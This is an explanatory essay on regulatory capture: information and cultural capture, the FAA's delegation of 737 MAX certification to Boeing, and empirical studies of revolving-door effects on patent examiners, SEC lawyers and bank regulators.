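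Hall and Deardorff wrote about legislators, but agencies are short of staff too. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, quotes a company official who spent about nine months leading work on a draft regulation for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The 300-page draft reached the EPA before the agency had really started on its own version, and the official said that it had "a tremendous impact". An EPA employee said of such arrangements, "We help them; they help us." Both quotations come from Coglianese's interviews for a 1994 doctoral thesis. They show that the practice existed, but the company official had some reason to exaggerate its success. A line-by-line comparison of the firm's draft with the final rule would be a better test of the draft's influence.

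A ban on gifts would not cover this kind of help, because the help supports officials' work rather than enriching them personally. Under this theory, the remedy is to give legislators and agencies enough researchers and drafters of their own to meet deadlines without the industry's draft, though they could still read it.

### Information capture

Wagner also describes how a firm can gain control of a decision by submitting large amounts of technically complex information. She calls this information capture and argues that it can happen even when officials are determined to resist.

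She traces the problem to the US system of public comments on proposed rules, known as notice-and-comment rulemaking. The agency must consider every comment, and a court can send the rule back if an important one goes unanswered. A company that might want to sue later therefore has good reason to raise every objection it can think of, in detail. Appeal courts limit the length of lawyers' briefs, but nothing limits how much a company can send to an agency.

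The agency defends itself by responding to everything it receives, so the rule and its explanation also grow longer. Groups with little money then find it harder to keep up, and they cannot easily raise more from donors for issues as technical as the steam-stripping of acrylic fibre. As these groups drop out, most of the objections and threats of lawsuits come from the regulated firms. The agency may concede many of the details to get the rule finished.

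Wagner's main example is a rule from the mid-1990s on toxic vapour from chemical storage tanks. The EPA required tightly sealed lids on most tanks and told companies to have an employee look at the seals once a year, rather than requiring continuous monitors or regular inspections with a gas detector. A company that found a leak had 45 days to fix it and could give itself two extensions of up to 30 days each. The company kept the inspection records on site and did not have to send them to any regulator.

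Twenty-two companies and industry associations, two public interest groups and four states or state associations took part in the consultation on the tanks. The tank requirements were part of a wider 223-page rule, for which the EPA had to settle more than a hundred disputed issues before a legal deadline. In its published explanation, the EPA gave no reason for such lenient inspections and no sign that anyone had objected to them. Wagner suspects that the public interest groups could not keep track of everything and that the agency was making concessions to industry. This is plausible, but she has no direct evidence, and yearly inspections may have been good enough.

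Wagner and two colleagues also counted the contacts that the EPA had recorded before it proposed each of its rules on hazardous air pollutants. The average rule involved 153 contacts with industry, nine with state and local regulators and 0.7 with public interest groups. Industry then commented on every rule, while public interest groups and state or local regulators commented on fewer than half. The study was preliminary, and it shows only that industry had far more opportunities to influence these rules, not how often it succeeded.

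If Wagner is right, industry should do best on technical rules that the press ignores, especially on details such as inspections. Major newspapers mentioned fewer than 15% of the air pollutant rules in her study. She proposes limits on what participants can submit. Inviting more comments without such limits could make the problem worse. She also proposes official advocates for groups that cannot afford to take part, more deference from courts when a wide range of groups has taken part, and letting agency staff develop some early proposals without outside pressure.

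Wagner thinks information capture can happen even when no company is trying to manipulate the agency. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires intent, so it excludes such cases, though they could harm the public as much as intentional capture does.

### Identity, status and relationships

Even an official with plenty of time and complete information has to decide whom to believe. Kwak (2014) argues in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* that three things can bias this judgement towards industry without any bribe or new evidence.

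One is identity, because people tend to trust members of their own group, even when the group means very little. In one experiment, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than other trainees, although the army had assigned them to platoons at random. Financial regulators may see bankers as their own group because so many people move between the two sides. From 2009 to mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists. Kwak also tells of a regulator stationed at a bank who said "No, I'm one of you" when an executive there mistook the regulator for one of the visitors from a new consumer protection agency.

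Status can also sway a regulator who lacks the information to judge a firm's claims. In one study, researchers called some participants "stars" after a trivia quiz, and the other players offered the stars more money in a bargaining game, even though the titles were effectively random. Before the financial crisis that began in 2007, banks had wealth, glamour and the support of famous economists. A regulator who could not follow the mathematics of a bank's risk model had to choose between an old rule that everyone knew was crude and a new theory supported by Nobel laureates.

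Relationships matter because people care what their regular contacts think of them. A study of supermarket cashiers found that they worked faster when fast colleagues could see them, but only if they often shared shifts with those colleagues. Gary Gensler, head of the US derivatives regulator, said in 2011 that his agency had held 475 meetings in five months, and he estimated that more than 90% were with large institutions or corporations. This fits Peltzman's observation that industry stays in touch with an agency after most of the public has stopped paying attention.

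The experiments are good evidence that these influences exist, but much weaker evidence about regulation, because most involved small sums and people with no professional duty to be impartial. Kwak accepts that in most cases nobody will be able to prove cultural capture decided a policy. In a 2016 blog post, *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, he conceded that regulatory decisions always have several sufficient causes and that data on regulators' social lives are hard to find.

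Researchers could still test some implications of his theory. Industry should have more influence where the issues are complex, the firms are prestigious, and regulators mix socially with people from the industry. This influence should also outlast influence that rests on the hope of a job, because a regulator who shares a firm's outlook has no reason to switch sides for a better offer.

Kwak suggests longer cooling-off periods to loosen regulators' ties to industry, recruitment from more varied backgrounds, and an official "devil's advocate" to argue against the agency's preferred view. He does not expect outside criticism to be enough. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan told a Federal Reserve conference that financial liberalisation was making the global financial system less stable. A vice chair of the Federal Reserve and a former Treasury secretary criticised him strongly, and the central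 bank did not change its policy.

### When dependence does no harm

Regulators must rely on firms for some of the information they need. CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, calls the links between financial regulators and firms "necessary dependencies" and says it is hard to judge objectively whether they are essential or corrupting. Von Knebel says AI regulators face an unavoidable tension, because they need the industry's expertise but become easier to capture when they seek it.

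Firms can also give governments useful information. Ludema, Mayda and Mishra (2013) studied bills in the US Congress from 1999 to 2006 to suspend tariffs on goods that manufacturers use as inputs. A suspension was significantly less likely to pass when more domestic competitors of the imports said they opposed it, even after the researchers accounted for lobbying spending. They conclude that the firms' messages contained information relevant to the decision. Legislators may also have been responding to the jobs and votes these firms represented, but lobbying money alone does not seem to explain the result.

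Regulators kept at a distance from firms could even end up knowing less. Kwak cites another finding by McCarty, that an agency may learn more from a firm's behaviour when the two want similar things. *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators* (Tai, 2025) uses a model to show that an agency's policy preferences can lead an outside party to produce better information than political leaders could obtain themselves. Such an agency may also protect the public from firms that have captured the politicians.

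These arguments show that regulators often gain more than they lose by depending on firms for information, but the dependence can still do harm. A firm has little reason to mislead a regulator about which valve fits which pipe, but a strong reason to do so when the answer decides whether it can sell a product. The danger then depends on whether someone else knows the facts and has an interest in correcting the firm. Importers and domestic producers have opposing interests in a tariff suspension, so each side can expose the other's exaggerations. In the storage tank case, the companies all wanted cheap inspections, and few outsiders had the time to argue.

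Where no rival firm will speak up, public interest groups may do so instead. In a companion paper on regulatory institutions (1988), Laffont and Tirole consider hearings where these groups can challenge a regulator who has sided with the industry. How well the hearings work depends partly on how effective the groups are as watchdogs, and they too need access to the facts.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that lawmakers and agencies cannot gather the detailed, changing knowledge they would need to write good rules for fast-moving technologies, and that large firms are likely to shape those rules. He would instead rely mainly on general laws about harm, fraud and contracts, which judges can apply case by case. Firms would then have fewer technical rules to influence, but courts also depend on evidence that firms hold. Courts usually act after someone has been hurt, which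 is a serious weakness when a hidden fault could kill hundreds of people at once.

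## What happened when aviation regulators relied on Boeing's own engineers?

Two almost new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the model in March 2017, after leaving most of the checking to Boeing's own employees. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, blames the crashes partly on regulatory capture. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But it draws on about 600,000 pages of records, so it gives an unusually full picture of what Boeing knew and the FAA didn't.

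### Why the FAA lets manufacturers check their own work

Under delegated certification, a firm's own employees carry out safety checks on the regulator's behalf. The FAA has used it for more than 50 years, as the law allows, and aviation authorities in other countries also use it. The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a modern airliner, and the people who know a new design best usually work for the company that made it. The company is supposed to check well-understood, low-risk parts while FAA engineers concentrate on whatever is new or critical to safety. The record before the 737 MAX crashes looked excellent, with one passenger death on American airlines from 2010 to 2018.

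Until 2005 the FAA appointed individual engineers to do this work, and they dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. A new rule that year let a company appoint and manage its own unit. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 "authorized representatives", whom Boeing paid and supervised. Boeing managers and advisers also stood between them and the FAA's engineers. The new system saved the agency time but made it harder for a worried representative to reach anyone at the FAA.

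In 2019, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries reviewed the certification of the 737 MAX. It found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 24 engineers, about one for every 60 Boeing representatives, and that only six of the engineers were senior. In 2013, the FAA had delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

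### What Boeing knew and what reached the FAA

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. It could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors measuring its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

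The table follows the account of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee.

| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot takes more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activates wrongly, and finds the result "catastrophic" | Boeing does not report the test. FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds |
| June 2013 | Employees agree to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an older system called speed trim | Early briefings present MCAS as a modification that works only in limited conditions |
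| 30 March 2016 | Managers let MCAS work at lower speeds and raise the most it can move the stabiliser from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees | Test pilots learn of the change, but the office overseeing Boeing and the group responsible for pilot training do not |
| Later that morning | The chief technical pilot for the 737 asks to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | An official in the training group, unaware of the redesign, agrees |
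| June 2016 | A representative asks what a faulty sensor would do, and a colleague wrongly replies that MCAS would shut down | Nobody passes on the concern |
| December 2016 and January 2017 | Boeing gains the authority to approve two safety assessments that cover MCAS | The agency gives up its earlier plan to approve both itself |
| August 2017 | Boeing finds that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors does not work on most of the fleet. A representative accepts a plan to fix it in 2020 | The agency does not hear of the fault until after the first crash |

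Boeing employees who met in 2013 wrote that they wanted to play down MCAS because they feared that stressing it was new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". One of the authorized representatives, whose job was to act for the FAA, approved the plan.

Boeing denies hiding anything. It told the committee in September 2020 that its employees had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA by name and described it as new. The committee accepts that Boeing sometimes did so. According to the international panel, Boeing gave the details in fragments to separate groups, so nobody at the agency could easily understand the system as a whole. None of the FAA's 88 "issue papers" on particular features of the MAX was about MCAS. The panel thought such a paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the control surface pilots use to raise the nose.

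The redesign of March 2016 made this danger much greater. MCAS could now move the stabiliser about four times as far in a single activation, and it could activate repeatedly. Boeing did not redo its failure analysis. According to a Courthouse News report on the Transportation Department inspector general's timeline of the certification, the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the changes, but its certifying engineers did not. Better communication within the FAA could therefore have made up for some of what Boeing left out.

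Boeing had a strong financial reason to keep pilot training short. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft, with an option on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and almost $400 million. The committee could not establish whether the pilot who asked for the change to the manual knew about that morning's redesign, or whether Boeing's omissions were deliberate deception or poor judgement.

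On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots, who had not been told the system existed, tried to raise it. All 189 people on board died. The FAA's emergency directive nine days later did not mention MCAS, and Boeing first described it to airlines three days after that. On 10 March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and all 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already acted.

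The DOT Office of Inspector General's February 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Ignorance is therefore a good explanation for why the FAA certified the aircraft in 2017, but a weaker one for why it left the aircraft in service during the winter after that crash.

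### Pressure on the people doing the checks

In November 2016, at the height of certification, Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives. 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee. Two former leaders of the MAX programme told the committee's staff that they knew about the survey, but they dismissed the idea that undue pressure was a significant issue.

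The survey doesn't show that pressure changed any particular decision. Some representatives raised the right questions about MCAS with their colleagues but did not take them to the FAA. The rules often did not require them to, and Boeing's procedures made direct contact difficult. The FAA could dismiss a representative for doing the job badly, but it seldom did. In one earlier case, the agency took more than three years to remove an engineer whose work had worried it.

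FAA staff felt pressure too. A survey of the agency's aviation safety organisation, carried out between October 2019 and February 2020, produced these results:

| Group | Finding |
|---|---|
| Certification staff | 56% thought outside pressure, such as from industry, got in the way of safety decisions |
| Certification staff | 54% thought the FAA did not delegate certification work appropriately |
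| All aviation safety staff | 49% thought the agency would not act on safety concerns |
| All aviation safety staff | 69% felt comfortable reporting safety concerns |

Only a quarter of the 7,147 employees replied, and they did so after two crashes had made the agency's failings front-page news. Unhappy staff may have been more likely to answer. Boeing's survey is better evidence in this respect, because it came before the crashes and the company had no reason to exaggerate the problem.

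### Was the FAA captured?

The MCAS case partly meets Carpenter and Moss's three-part standard of proof for capture. The FAA was supposed to have its own engineers review new and safety-critical systems, but it did not do so for MCAS. Boeing employees wanted less scrutiny and planned how to get it.

But the officials who took MCAS out of the manual did not have the evidence, so they were not favouring Boeing over it. This is closer to the problem of a firm choosing which test results to submit. The standard for capture also requires a repeated pattern, and an agency that a firm has misled about one system may still be strict about the next.

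The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee has better evidence of capture in cases where FAA engineers knew the facts but their managers sided with Boeing. One case concerned the MAX's rudder cable. Fragments from a disintegrating engine can cut such controls, as they did on a DC-10 that crashed in Iowa in 1989, killing 112 people. In 1997 the FAA warned Boeing that fitting new engines to the 737 would mean revisiting the issue. When the MAX came up for certification, at least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts, recommended against accepting the existing design. Managers accepted it, replying that the agency had followed all its rules and procedures.

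On the 787 Dreamliner, Boeing stopped fitting a copper foil that protected the wing's fuel tanks from lightning, and it built about 40 sets of wings without the foil before the FAA had approved the change. The FAA's Boeing office rejected the change on 22 February 2019. Boeing appealed, and a week later FAA managers reversed the decision.

These cases are not conclusive, because managers are entitled to overrule engineers and some may have honestly thought Boeing was right. The committee also does not show that either decision caused an accident, or how much it raised the risk of one. The 787 battery case comes closer to showing harm. A former FAA engineer testified that managers had not backed a colleague's proposal to enclose the batteries in steel and had left the decision to Boeing's unit. After two battery incidents involving fire and smoke in January 2013, the FAA grounded the 787 and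 required a steel enclosure.

Understaffing explains some of the FAA's reliance on Boeing. In June 2019 an FAA employee objected that managers were handing a 787 safety assessment to Boeing because the agency could not keep up with the delivery schedule. An understaffed regulator may defer to a company without wanting to please anyone, but the company benefits just as much.

Congress had authorised delegation, and in 2012 it told the FAA to work with industry on problems in its certification process. The FAA set up a committee, jointly chaired by one of its own managers and a Boeing employee, and then expanded delegation on the committee's advice. Boeing therefore helped design the system that oversaw it, but at the invitation of an agency following instructions from Congress. If this was capture, industry may have achieved some of it by influencing legislation rather than the FAA.

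Other investigators put less weight on capture. In Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (2020), two senior Republicans on the House committee said that the FAA had followed its process but relied on assumptions that it and Boeing now had to re-examine. The DOT Office of Inspector General agreed that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, and it blamed poor communication and weak guidance on adding new technology to old models. But the Senate Commerce Committee, under a Republican chair, concluded that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure when the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

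The evidence for capture is stronger for the decisions in which managers overruled their engineers than for MCAS, the failure that killed people. That failure happened mainly because Boeing's disclosure was incomplete and the agency's engineers were too few and too poorly connected to each other to notice what was missing.

### What changed after the crashes

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but put new conditions on it. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can alter an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots, and how it might fail. Before delegating the approval of a critical design feature, the FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond. These rules address the MCAS case, in which Boeing had broken no rule by not disclosing the ten-second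 test.

The Act also requires the FAA to approve each new member of a company's certification unit, protects members' right to speak to FAA staff directly, and lets the agency fine supervisors who interfere with their work, but the company still pays them. In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by the Act reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit to reduce interference, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs.

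Extra powers are also of limited use without enough people to exercise them. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reports that the FAA was still struggling with limited engineering resources. The FAA accepted all 14 of the DOT Office of Inspector General's recommendations, but the office doubted whether FAA oversight could reliably spot the next serious risk in Boeing's unit.

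The FAA also took some work back from Boeing. In 2019 it stopped letting the company issue airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft, which confirm that a newly built plane matches the approved design and is safe to fly. It did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production defects. In September 2025 the FAA began alternating weeks with Boeing in issuing the certificates. A few months earlier, it had renewed Boeing's wider authority to do delegated work, for a three-year term that runs into 2028.

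Taking back these certificates gave the FAA a closer view of Boeing's factories, which had serious quality problems. But it would not have prevented the 2018 and 2019 crashes, because the MCAS flaw was part of the design the FAA had approved.

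## Does a past or future industry job change what regulators do?

Investigators found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the FAA's own engineers, but did not establish why. Critics of such decisions often suspect that an official went easy on a firm because they used to work there or hoped to work there next. This is rarely possible to prove or rule out from one case, so researchers have looked for patterns across hundreds or thousands of decisions.

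The hope of an industry job could make an official more lenient or stricter. An official may be lenient to please a future employer, or at least not annoy it. According to the reputation hypothesis, officials who want industry jobs regulate harder to show their skill. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traces this idea to economic models that Che and Salant published in 1995. If employers pay for knowledge of the rules, officials have a reason to master them. Employers who cannot judge ability directly may also go by an official's record, which gives officials a reason to build an impressive one.

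In Che's model, how officials behave depends largely on what future employers want from them. If employers want someone who can influence the agency, officials gain more from making friends there than from becoming good regulators.

### Why a job offer can replace a bribe

A firm that has received a favourable decision has no legal duty to hire the official who made it, and the official cannot sue over a broken promise. The prediction of leniency therefore depends on the firm keeping its word, which economists who model such deals often just assume. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, explain why a firm might keep it.

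In their model, a firm repeatedly seeks approval for new products and deals with a different expert at the agency each time. Each product earns the firm G. With probability q the product is unsafe, and then it does damage D to other people. They assume that

D > G > qD

An unsafe product therefore does more harm than it is worth, but approving it is the better choice when nobody knows whether it is safe. An expert who finds evidence of danger can get the product approved just by keeping quiet. Suppose the gain from approval (G) is $10 million, the damage from an unsafe product (D) is $30 million, and the chance that the product is unsafe (q) is one in five. The expected damage is $6 million, which is less than the gain, so the government approves the product unless it hears evidence of danger. If the expert hides that evidence, the firm gains $10 million and everyone else loses $30 million.

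The firm can reward the silent expert with a well-paid job, and later experts will see that it did. Suppose the job costs the firm $1 million more than the expert's work is worth. Breaking the promise would save the firm that $1 million, but the next expert would have no reason to keep quiet, and the firm would lose a net gain of $9 million. A firm that deals with the agency often therefore has a reason to keep its word. Officials have no reason to trust a firm that expects to deal with the agency only once, because it has no reason to keep its promise.

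A firm cannot use a bribe to advertise its reliability in this way, because it has to hide the bribe. A bribe also requires an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower could report. With jobs, the two sides never need to discuss a deal, because officials can see whom the firm has hired before. If anyone objects to a hire, the firm can say it wanted the person's skills. This makes it very hard to prove intent, which Carpenter and Moss require for a finding of capture.

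The same ambiguity could weaken the firm's message, though, because officials who see a former colleague get a good job also have to guess whether the firm was rewarding leniency or ability. If they guess ability, the hire may encourage them to be better regulators.

### Patent examiners and the firms that hired them

The best evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, whose examiners decide whether to grant patents. Most inventors pay a law firm to file the application and argue with the examiner, and these firms like to hire former examiners. An examiner with two years' experience earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000 in 2024, while a newly qualified patent attorney could earn as much as $160,000.

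In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked more than a million patent applications from 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who decided them and to any firms that later hired those examiners. Chicago Booth, where Wollmann works, puts the number of examiners at more than 10,000. Examiners who later left to represent applicants had handled 7% of the applications.

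Patent examination suits this question unusually well because each examiner works alone and busy supervisors approve most decisions without much checking. Every letter an examiner sends to a law firm has the firm's name on its cover sheet. The patent office sends each application to a small specialist group and assigns it almost at random within the group, so examiners cannot choose easy applications from a firm they like.

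A simple comparison could still mislead, because some examiners are generous to everyone and some law firms write better applications. Suppose an examiner grants 75% of the applications from one firm and 65% of the rest. If her colleagues also grant that firm's applications two percentage points more often than others, the firm's quality may explain two of the ten points, leaving eight to be explained. Tabakovic and Wollmann used regressions to make this kind of adjustment for every examiner and firm.

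Patent examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. Applications from these firms were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more likely to be granted, and the average grant rate was 63%.

Examiners could not be sure which firm would have a vacancy, so anyone hoping for a job had reason to please several. Tabakovic and Wollmann could not see where else the examiners had hoped to work, so they looked at other law firms in the eventual employer's ZIP code. Surveys suggest that location matters greatly to people choosing between similar jobs. Grant rates for these firms were 6.2 to 11% higher, even though none of them had hired the examiner.

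If examiners were lowering their standards, the extra patents should also have been worse. Citations by later patents are a common measure of quality, and patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27% fewer. Patents granted to other firms in the same ZIP code received 6 to 8% fewer, a difference that could be due to chance. Future employers also seem to have received broader patents. Examiners usually narrow a patent by making the applicant qualify its claims, which adds an average of 65 words to the shortest independent claim. For future employers, the increase was about 12 to 14 words smaller, though errors in the claims data make this result less certain.

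### Could something else explain the pattern?

An examiner might admire a law firm, and so be more likely both to grant its applications and to apply for a job there. Alternatively, an examiner who happened to receive a run of good applications from one firm would have granted more of them, and might then have decided that the firm was a good place to work.

Examiners have more to gain from pleasing a possible employer when firms are hiring, whereas their admiration for a firm should not depend much on the economy. Law firms hired about three times as many examiners in strong years such as 2005 as in weak ones such as 2009. Examiners' extra leniency towards their future employers averaged 16 percentage points in years of strong job growth, compared with 7.4 in years of weak growth.

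The locations of the examiners' old universities help test the other possibility. Examiners who left the patent office tended to take jobs near where they had studied, as people often do. They had chosen their universities before they saw any applications, so a run of good applications cannot have caused that choice. Tabakovic and Wollmann found that examiners who later left for law firms had granted more patents to firms near their old universities. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern, which suggests that examiners in general were not just favouring places they knew.

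This test is imperfect because examiners who feel most attached to their old college town may be the most likely both to favour its firms and to go back there. But that attachment would not explain why leniency towards future employers grew in years when firms were hiring.

The study is much better evidence that examiners favoured possible employers than that law firms tried to make them do so. In an article for the Cato Institute, Tabakovic and Wollmann acknowledge that leniency may not be the main reason law firms hire examiners, because they also value experience of the patent office. They add that an examiner can show skill while granting a patent, much as an academic referee can list a paper's weaknesses and then dismiss them. So the examiners may have been trying to please firms that never asked for favours. The public would still get worse patents, but this would not be capture by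 Carpenter and Moss's definition.

The examiners who left were generally competent. Excluding patents granted to future or possible employers, the patents they granted received about 6 to 9% more citations than their colleagues' patents. Tabakovic and Wollmann are reluctant to read too much into this difference, but they say it should make regulators cautious about restricting examiners' later careers. The prospect of a good job may attract talented people and make them work harder on most of their cases.

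### Tougher lawyers at the SEC

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock markets, also loses many staff to the private sector. According to *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (2023), more than 400 former employees filed notice between 2001 and 2010 that they intended to represent someone before the agency.

deHaan and colleagues followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 58% were still at the SEC, 31% had left for private law firms and 11% had gone elsewhere. The researchers could not judge toughness by who won, because 93% of the cases ended in a settlement. Instead, they looked at how much money the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

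SEC lawyers who left for law firms differed little from other SEC lawyers. They collected more money in cases where the SEC collected any, but they were no more likely to work on cases with criminal proceedings or a charge against the chief executive.

The pattern became clearer when the researchers looked at which law firms the lawyers had joined. They measured how much a firm specialised in SEC work by counting how often it had defended clients in the sample. A move from the middle of this scale to the 75th percentile went with:

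- 28% more money collected
- a 6.8% increase in the likelihood of criminal proceedings
- a 7.4% increase in the likelihood of a charge against the chief executive, though this result was only weakly significant.

These firms should value SEC experience most, so the pattern fits the reputation hypothesis. It would also appear if talented lawyers won more and then received better job offers, even if they hadn't worked harder to get them. The results held when the researchers allowed for each lawyer's law school, experience and estimated likelihood of leaving. Those are rough measures of talent, but under either explanation the lawyers who left had been tough while at the SEC.

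A bigger limitation is that the study covers only cases the SEC had already decided to bring. An official who wanted to help a company could help it more by preventing a case altogether. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his organisation had found contacts between current and former SEC staff "long before an investigation got to the litigation stage". deHaan and colleagues tried to test for this indirectly. In scandals with heavy press coverage, the SEC has little choice but to bring a case, so a lenient lawyer would have to go easy later. They found no sign of such leniency, but they had no data on investigations the SEC dropped.

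The SEC study also found no lawyer who had joined a law firm he had faced in one of these cases. It can therefore show whether lawyers who left had been tough in general, but not whether they would have been more lenient towards a future employer. The patent study found favouritism by comparing the treatment of future employers with that of other firms.

### Bank regulators who leave when enforcement is strict

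In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) used CVs from a professional networking site to trace the careers of about 34,000 people who had worked for American bank regulators. They reasoned that if banks reward leniency with jobs, fewer regulators should leave for the private sector when and where their agency is being strict. They measured strictness by counting the most severe public orders, such as those that force a bank to change its behaviour or risk closure.

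Departures were slightly more common in places and years with many such orders. More people also joined the regulators in those places and years, and the link with strictness was about six times as strong for arrivals as for departures. Lucca and colleagues suggest that people join to learn complicated rules and leave when they can sell that knowledge, a pattern they call "regulatory schooling". This still carries a risk, because officials who expect to profit from knowing the rules have a reason to make them more complicated than they need to be.

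Lucca and colleagues describe their test as "admittedly naïve", and it is weaker evidence than the studies of patents or SEC lawyers because it shows how many people moved in each state and year, but not what any of them had done for a particular bank. Regulators issue the most orders when banks are in trouble, and a bank in trouble may want to hire someone who understands the orders, however strict that person was. They also cite related research in which state regulators who gave banks harsher ratings lost more staff to the private sector. This fits their view, but it also doesn't show whether individual officials went easier on the banks that hired them.

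### Who does the hiring

Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research on departures from the SEC inconclusive. The wider evidence also looks contradictory, but much of the disagreement may arise because researchers studied different jobs and made different comparisons.

| Officials | Comparison | Who hires them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent examiners | The same examiner's decisions on different firms | Law firms whose applications they decide | More lenient to future employers |
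| SEC trial lawyers | Lawyers who left for law firms and lawyers who did not | Law firms that defend companies against the SEC | About as tough overall, and tougher among those who joined specialist firms |
| Bank regulators | Places and years with more or fewer strict orders | Banks and other private employers | More departures when enforcement is strict |

The effect of a future industry job probably depends partly on whether the employer benefits from a tough official. A patent law firm loses when an examiner is strict with its applications. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC loses nothing when an SEC lawyer wins a large sum from another firm's client. It learns that the lawyer is good, and companies' fear of the SEC may bring it more business.

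The type of work also matters, because patent examiners can do favours more easily than SEC lawyers but have more difficulty earning a reputation for toughness. An SEC lawyer's results appear in public court records, where employers can find them, and the cases in the study had more than two SEC lawyers on average. A patent examiner usually decides alone, and one more doubtful patent among thousands is unlikely to attract attention.

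Nobody has tested these explanations properly, because the three groups of officials differ in many other ways. Comparing people who did the same job but left for different kinds of employers would help. For example, if examiners who later joined firms that mostly challenge patents had been strict, that would suggest the employer's interests matter more than the nature of the work.

The two effects can also occur together, as research on credit rating analysts suggests. These analysts, who judge how likely borrowers are to repay, work for private companies rather than regulators, but they too sometimes join the firms they have judged. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite research in which analysts gave slightly higher ratings to their future employers. According to deHaan and colleagues, a 2013 version of the same research found that analysts who left to join a firm they had rated tended to be tough,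 except in their last year. An ambitious official could likewise build a reputation by being tough in most cases and do favours in a few.

### Officials who arrive from industry

An official who comes from industry may favour it without wanting anything in return. Early research on this covered the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting and telephones. According to deHaan and colleagues, Gormley (1979) and Cohen (1986) both found that commissioners who had worked in the industry were more supportive of it.

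The economist Ernesto Dal Bó later objected that it is hard to separate the effect of a commissioner's career from the effect of their political party. A president who wants light regulation may choose people who come from the industry and also share the president's politics. Such commissioners might have voted the same way even if they had never worked in the industry.

According to Lucca and colleagues, Cohen also found that commissioners who went on to work in the industry gave it more support in their final year in office. Party explains this change less easily, since people rarely change their politics just before they leave a job, so it looks more like the effect of a future employer than of a past one. At the SEC, deHaan and colleagues found only weak signs of such a change. Lawyers in their last year before joining a law firm were less likely to charge a chief executive, but among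 the 15 lawyers for whom the study had both early and late cases, there was no clear difference between the two.

In *Conflicted Regulators*, Kubic, Toynbee and Silva (2024) studied the SEC accountants who review companies' financial statements. Most of them used to work for one of the Big Four accounting firms, which audit most public companies in the United States. A reviewer may therefore have to check accounts that their old firm approved. The researchers used freedom of information requests to learn the backgrounds of more than 250 accountants and examined over 19,000 reviews.

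*Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, a McCombs School of Business summary of a study published in 2026, reports how often SEC teams caught errors in accounts that companies later had to correct. Teams with no link to the auditor caught the error 32% of the time, while teams that included someone from the auditor's staff caught it 16 to 19% of the time, depending on team size. The study's 2024 working paper put the difference at about 30%, so its exact size is uncertain, but both versions show a large one.

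The connected reviewers asked fewer questions about the parts of the accounts that later turned out to be wrong. When they did ask about those parts, the company was less likely to correct them. The bias was strongest in a reviewer's first three to five years at the SEC and then began to fade. It was also weaker among reviewers who had worked elsewhere between the accounting firm and the SEC.

The SEC seems to recognise the problem in a reviewer's first year, when the chance of being assigned a company audited by their old firm was only 3%. By the second year it was 25%, although the bias continued for years after that.

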